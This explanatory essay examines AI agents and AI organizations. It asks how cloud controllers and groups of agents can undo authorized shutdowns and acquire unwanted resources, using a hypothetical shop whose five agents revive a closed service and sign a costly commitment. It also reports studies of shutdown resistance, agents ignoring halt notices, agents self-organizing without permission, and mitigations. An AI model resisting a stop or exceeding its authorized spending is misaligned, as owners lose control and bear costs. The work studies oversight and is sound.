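If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way with probability 0.75, heading right gives it a 0.30 chance of the cheese and heading left gives it 0.70. After enough attempts to learn this, the mouse will start heading left, whereas a wind-up toy would keep going right.

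An autoscaler fails the test because its policy is its formula, which doesn't change. When it goes from four replicas to six, only the formula's output changes. If extra replicas no longer reduce the load, the autoscaler still uses the same formula and keeps adding replicas until it reaches its maximum.

Buildkite's second outage was an accidental, harsher version of this test, because adding Pods had the opposite of its usual effect. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in which someone converts a heater into a cooler, and the existing thermostat also fails because it doesn't adapt.

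The best objection is that the result depends on how we describe the autoscaler's choice. Suppose a service's total load is 360 points and the target is 60 per server, so the autoscaler settles on six servers. If the company moves the service to machines half as fast, the same work creates a load of 720 points and the autoscaler settles on 12. An experimenter who recorded only the final number of servers would see the autoscaler choose differently because each server now did less to reduce the load. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables, including how coarse they are, can affect whether their method finds an agent.

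Under the second condition of their formal method, a system that acts for the sake of a result should stop responding to changes in that result once its actions can't affect it. If the mouse's choice of direction had no effect on where it ended up, moving the cheese would give it no reason to turn around. Similarly, if the number of servers had no effect on load, an agent that cared only about load would have no reason to prefer one number to another. But the autoscaler would still go to its maximum if the load stayed at 90% and to its minimum if the load stayed at 30%, because it doesn't take account of whether its reaction will change the load.

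This answers the objection, but the difference is visible only when someone breaks the normal link between servers and load. In ordinary operation, an autoscaler can look very much like an agent that wants to keep its servers at 60%.

An engineer could also write an autoscaler that checks whether each addition helped and stops if several in a row did not. We could describe it as changing its policy or as following one fixed policy with an extra rule. On Dennett's view, it would differ slightly in degree from an autoscaler without the check. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which draws on his essay, recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents".

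### Testing the engineers and controllers together

Kenton and colleagues do, however, count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy usually doesn't, because it no longer changes.

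Engineers and their autoscalers, considered as one system, also pass the test. Buildkite, for example, changed its rule for adding Pods after its second outage. The combined system also meets the second condition, because engineers control load to keep overloaded servers from failing customers. If load stopped affecting customers or costs, engineers would have no reason to keep it near 60%.

One might object that almost anything would count as an agent by this test. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would choose a larger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and rock together would count as an agent, although only the plumber adapts. Kenton and colleagues accept something like this, and consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

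The method can also mistake a group for a single agent. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a human and a robot that share a goal, they get one agent instead of two, which they count as an error. So we can't tell from a positive result for Buildkite's engineers and autoscaler whether the autoscaler is part of an agent or only a tool that agents use. If the result is due entirely to the engineers' later changes, "tool" seems the better description.

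Even if the combined system is an agent, its goals are the engineers' goals. It acquired unwanted Pods while the autoscaler followed a fixed rule that no engineer had yet changed.

The DN42 agent is harder to classify, because no short formula predicts what it will do. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available way to explain how language models behave. DN42's members effectively adopted it when they told the agent to read the guide and ask its owner for permission. A language model's policy, like other trained policies, may stay fixed after training, but the model can still respond to new information in its instructions, so it might pass Kenton and colleagues' test, which an autoscaler fails. An operator could check by telling the agent that a second set of servers would not speed up the scan and seeing whether it rented them anyway.

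## From infrastructure to organizations of AI agents

A company could divide its engineers' work among several AI agents, so that one monitors the website, another rents machines and a third installs new versions. Together they would form an AI organization, a group of AI agents with divided tasks that works toward a common assignment. The argument that such an organization could gather resources and resist shutdown without any agent intending it has five premises:

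1. Cloud infrastructure already gathers unwanted resources and undoes authorized stops, and no part of it intends either.
2. AI organizations will run on this infrastructure, and their owners will judge them by metrics such as uptime and cost.
3. Agents with separate duties, such as restoring service and securing capacity, can together undo a stop while each only does its own job.
4. A stop may look like a fault to an agent that nobody has told about it.
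5. AI agents can find new ways to restore a service, so no single place to stop it is guaranteed to work.

The premise about infrastructure has the best support. Puppet restarted Reddit's autoscaler, for example, and Cloud Run supplied Milkie Way with replicas that nobody there had chosen to run. Shen, Zhu and colleagues note in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026) that companies already use groups of agents for programming, data analysis and customer service. There is much less evidence about how a group of agents would respond to an attempt to stop it, so it helps to work through an imaginary case.

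### Five agents and one order

Suppose an online shop has a service that recommends products. It runs on ten instances that cost $0.10 an hour each, or $720 for all ten over 30 days. Five agents look after it:

- The reliability agent has to keep the service answering 99.9% of requests.
- The capacity agent makes sure that there are enough machines.
- The cost agent looks for savings.
- The deployment agent keeps the running programs matched to the files in Git.
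- The purchasing agent rents the machines that other agents request, at the lowest hourly price it can find.

On a Friday evening, the owner decides to close the service to save money, so they tell only the cost agent.

1. At 18:00 the cost agent obeys. It sets the service's replica count to zero, confirms that no replicas are running and reports that the service is off.
2. At 18:02 the reliability agent's test requests fail. From outside, a closed service looks the same as a broken one, so the agent asks the deployment agent to restore the last working state.
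3. At 18:05 the deployment agent finds ten replicas listed in Git and none in the cluster. It applies the file, and the service comes back.
4. At 18:15 the cost agent notices this and sets the count to zero again.
5. At 18:17 the reliability agent detects a second total failure and suspects a fault in the cloud region. It asks for ten instances in another region. The capacity agent passes on the request and keeps the original ten as spares until someone explains the failures.
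6. At 18:25 the purchasing agent finds that instances cost only $0.07 an hour with a one-year commitment, so it commits the shop to ten. The deployment agent installs the service on them.

The shop now has 20 instances for a service that its owner has closed, and it owes $6,132 over the next year for the ten new ones. The cost agent checks the original cluster, finds no replicas and again reports that the service is off. This is both shutdown resistance and unintended resource acquisition, but no agent disobeyed an order it had received.

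Much of this could happen without AI. Argo CD reversed kube-green's scheduled shutdowns in the same way the deployment agent reverses the cost agent's. But an ordinary controller could have moved the service to another region only if an engineer had prepared for that. The reliability agent worked out the move itself, from a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis.

The metrics also contributed. If the shop had judged the purchasing agent by total spending instead of hourly price, the agent would have had reason to rent by the hour. The uptime target could be fully met, but that didn't help, because a closed service is far below 99.9%.

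### The same order with safeguards

The table shows what happens if the owner gives the same order, again only to the cost agent, after the shop has added one safeguard.

| Safeguard | Effect | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may restore a service only once a day without asking a person | The stop at 18:15 holds | The service runs for ten minutes after the first stop |
| Rented instances expire after 24 hours unless a person renews them | The new instances cost $24 instead of $6,132 | The expiry looks like another fault, so the agents may rent ten more |
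| The service may cost at most $800 a month | The shop can't rent the second ten, which would raise the monthly bill to $1,224 | The service can return on its original instances |
| The cost agent records the stop where every agent must check before acting | The reliability agent finds the record at 18:02 and leaves the service off | Requests already in progress may still go through |

A restart limit has to count every method of restoring the service toward one total. If the shop counted applying a file and moving to another region separately, the agents could do each once, which is all they did in the original example. Leases and spending caps limit what the agents can acquire, but they apply equally to services the owner wants and those the owner has closed.

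Only the stop record removes the original misunderstanding, because it shows why the test requests are failing. However, an agent may miss or ignore a notice. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent agents a notice to halt while they were checking a server's health. The agents mentioned the notice in all 20 runs where it appeared in the conversation and in none of the 20 where it appeared in a command's output, but they didn't stop in any of the 40 runs.

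Those agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are old models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same task. Enforcement by a program outside the model worked better, stopping all 120 runs across six models by ending the agent's loop when the notice appeared. In the shop, the deployment tool and the cloud account would similarly block the recommendation service from starting while the stop record exists, whatever an agent requests.

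### Work that is already under way

Suppose the purchasing agent had sent its order for ten instances one second before the stop took effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. A controller cancels a task, revokes its credential and confirms that the local process has exited. But a remote queue has already accepted a message from the task, so another machine can still carry out the work.

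Shutting down everything connected with the task would go too far, because the remote machine may also be doing work for someone else. If one of the shop's machines serves both recommendations and payments, it should stop serving recommendations and keep processing payments. Zhu and Wang propose recording whose authority each piece of work depends on. When the owner withdraws an authority, every service that could act on it must set up its own barrier against further work. Each service then reports whether the work has ended, is still running or has a status that can't be determined. A missing report is never treated as success.

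They tried this with a scheduled action in a small test program. The action still took effect in two runs that only canceled the task and in one that only withdrew its authority centrally. It did not take effect in either of the two runs that combined the withdrawal with a barrier at the service that would have carried out the action.

The order of the steps also matters. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Stopping the agent would start the task, so an operator has to disable the task first. The shop's reliability agent responds to missing answers in much the same way, so the owner should suspend its permission to restore the service before shutting the service down.

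Lu recommends keeping a protected record of everything each agent starts or delegates, and having a separate program check after a shutdown that all of it has stopped. An incomplete record makes it harder to stop the right work without interrupting unrelated tasks. Even with a complete record, a shutdown can't undo effects outside the operator's control, such as the shop's one-year commitment.

Common software for building agents doesn't yet provide such stops reliably. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. All six let through some actions they should have blocked. Five paused one action for a person's approval but let a parallel action continue, so a refusal could come too late. Some actions also took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout.

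In 215 of 1,200 runs with real models on these frameworks, an action went through during a pause. On a more realistic benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw didn't appear. Khan also built a gate outside the frameworks that holds or rejects actions during a stop. It blocked every violation in the tests, but it works only if every action has to pass through it.

These experiments concern the software around the agents or the response of one agent at a time. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they ordered a whole group of AI agents to stop, or ordered only one member to stop and measured what the others did. They could test this with the shop's five agents by giving the order to one agent in some runs and to all five in others, then comparing how long the service kept running and how many machines it gained.

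### Agents that can read the order

The example depends on the agents' failure to communicate. A ReplicaSet controller has no way to determine why a Pod has disappeared, but the reliability agent could have seen in the cluster's log that the cost agent had set the count to zero, and asked why. One message would have prevented everything after 18:02. Better still, a cost agent that understood the purpose of its order would have warned the other four before changing anything. An AI organization might therefore be easier to stop than the controllers it runs on, because its members can understand an order in ordinary language and apply it to cases that nobody listed.

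However, the other agents may have good reason not to trust such a message. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) covers the design decisions behind a harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools. It recommends treating text from other agents as information and not as authority to act, since an attacker could have influenced the agent that wrote it. Biyani and colleagues' results support this caution, because some models obeyed stop requests that the researchers had hidden in data. If the shop follows this advice, the reliability agent has to ask the owner instead of relying on the cost agent's word.

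The owner may not reply until Monday, so the shop needs rules for whether a service stays on or off while an agent waits for an answer. Recommendations and payments need different rules, because leaving recommendations off for a weekend would lose the shop a few sales, but an attacker who could turn off payments with a forged message would do serious damage.

An agent can also misunderstand a stop that its own harness reports. Joshi describes a fault in which a harness shuts down while an approval request is open, and the closing program returns "cancel". The agent then takes this as a person's refusal. The reliability agent at the shop made the opposite mistake when it took a person's decision for a fault.

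### How groups compared with single agents

Agents in a group might correct one another's mistakes. To test this, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organizations that used the same model.

Ten of the tasks were consulting assignments based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. The researchers based this task on the case of Countrywide Financial, which faced a $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they communicated by email.

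The other two tasks went to software teams, each with a project manager who divided the work among programmers. One team had to recommend news articles from a collection where false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Each result received a business score and an ethics score. For the consulting tasks, a language model graded ethics using principles adapted from the published document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers measured the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

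With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations on average scored higher than single agents on business but 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals could earn perfect ethics scores. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organizations also rated the single agents as more ethical, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the organizations.

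The researchers read the agents' records and suggested two causes. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics, while a single agent saw the whole problem. When some agents objected, the others often ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, a programmer who had written a more balanced method approved a colleague's plan that maximized false stories. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

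A stop order could get lost in either of these ways. The purchasing agent might receive a request for ten machines without learning why anyone needs them, and the others might ignore a cost agent that keeps objecting. But this is only an analogy, because Shen and colleagues never ordered their organizations to stop or measured whether the organizations acquired resources.

The ethics gap also depended heavily on the model. The table shows how far organizations' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

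| Task | Gap with Claude Opus 4.1 | Gap with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, the newer model improved single agents and organizations by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. OpenAI's models showed no gap in most scenarios, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group. Varying the size and structure of the consulting organization made little difference. Working in a group therefore doesn't always make models behave worse, but a company can't assume that single agents' good behavior will carry over to a group.

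### Accident and intention

The premise that agents can find new ways to restore a service may undermine the conclusion that no agent intends to resist. At 18:17 the reliability agent was working around what it took to be a regional fault. If it had known about the owner's order and moved the service anyway, it would have been working around the order on purpose.

Telling every agent about the stop should therefore prevent most accidental resistance. Any resistance that remains is more likely to be deliberate, but some might still be accidental. The GPT-4o agents that mentioned the notice and then finished their health check may have just continued following their instructions. An agent could also interpret an order too narrowly. If the owner closes "the recommendation service", the deployment agent might keep sending recommendation emails because a different program produces them.

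It is hard to predict deliberate resistance from cloud infrastructure, because its controllers have no information about whether a person wants them to stop. Tests on single models are more relevant. In these tests, resistance ranges from almost none to almost total, depending on the model, the task and the wording. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for another problem would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

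Thorstad gives four reasons why this is weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe:

- The models' actions would have caused no significant harm.
- The result comes from a single study of one task.
- The problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4. It still resisted in 72% of runs after a prompt told it to allow the shutdown, while the other two resisted in 2% or fewer.
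- In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

These are good reasons for caution about a single agent's motives. The result about clear instructions is less reassuring for an organization, because an instruction helps only the agents that receive it.

### Processes that outlast their members

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a broader argument about groups, describing processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep walking and the missing person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may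 be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that person alone.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, explained that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles explain an outcome better than particular agents do. In the shop, restoring the service is such a role. If the owner switched off the reliability agent and the company automatically replaced it, the replacement would see the same failed tests and might make the same requests.

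In Critch's main story, competing companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and any company that automates too slowly falls behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and people come to depend on them too much to shut them down. Eventually production uses up resources that people need to survive. In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate too, but the outcome is the same. Competition acts as the control loop, like a controller that replaces any missing Pod. Critch concludes that shutting down one AI system or company may not be enough, though he advises against treating the process itself as an agent.

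Critics replied that the scenario requires individual systems to fail in ordinary ways, because an automated manager that served its owners well would warn them where the company was heading. They argued that competition can explain why companies produce a great deal, but not why their owners stop benefiting from the proceeds.

Critch answered that systems serve their owners only to a degree. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million right decisions in a row. He also expected company boards to tell their automated managers to consult them less often, because frequent consultation would slow the company down. Each board might want all companies to be more careful but fail to reach an agreement with the others. The failure would then be in the bargaining between companies, since the managers would be following instructions.

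The same disagreement applies to the shop. A critic could say that the reliability agent served its owner badly, because the owner would have wanted it to ask before moving a service to another region. Critch could reply that the agent did its assigned job and that the shop had no shared record of stops. Either change would have worked. But the shop's owner has authority over all five agents and can stop them after discovering the misunderstanding, while nobody in Critch's story has that authority over all the companies. The shop therefore supports his point about how roles combine, but not his prediction that people would be unable to intervene.

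An incident in July 2026 is mixed evidence on whether roles outlast agents. About 1,200 OpenAI agents organized themselves without permission during a test, and the agent that started the group handed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran down, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the group's main project slowed sharply after the runs of many agents, including its coordinators, had ended. The agents also knew that they were acting outside their assignment, so this was not unintended resource acquisition.

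### A legal duty to be stoppable

Some legal scholars want laws to require that operators can stop AI systems. The European Union's AI Act already requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that a button is not enough for AI agents, because several parties may control them and their work may continue elsewhere after one part stops.

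Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the technical means were usually missing for AI agents, and the legal authority was usually missing for informational and economic harms.

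Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every site where someone could halt an AI agent system. Authorities would also have emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, for example at a cloud provider. At the online shop, the sites would include the agents, the cluster and both cloud regions. But the shop could have met this duty and still had the same problem that evening. Every stop may have worked at 18:00, but the owner used one and didn't tell the agents in charge of the others. A useful law would therefore also need to cover coordination. Perez found that none of the 40 documents covers it completely.

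A stop at the infrastructure level can also affect more people than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access returned on July 1.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "legal kill switch" that would end an agent's legal authority to act and invalidate all credentials derived from it, including those of any agents it had delegated work to. The switch would not require the agent's cooperation. If the shop's owner used it at 18:00, none of the five agents could restore the service or rent more machines, but using it at 18:30 would leave the ten new instances running. The DN42 agent's servers would likewise have kept running if its AWS key had expired.
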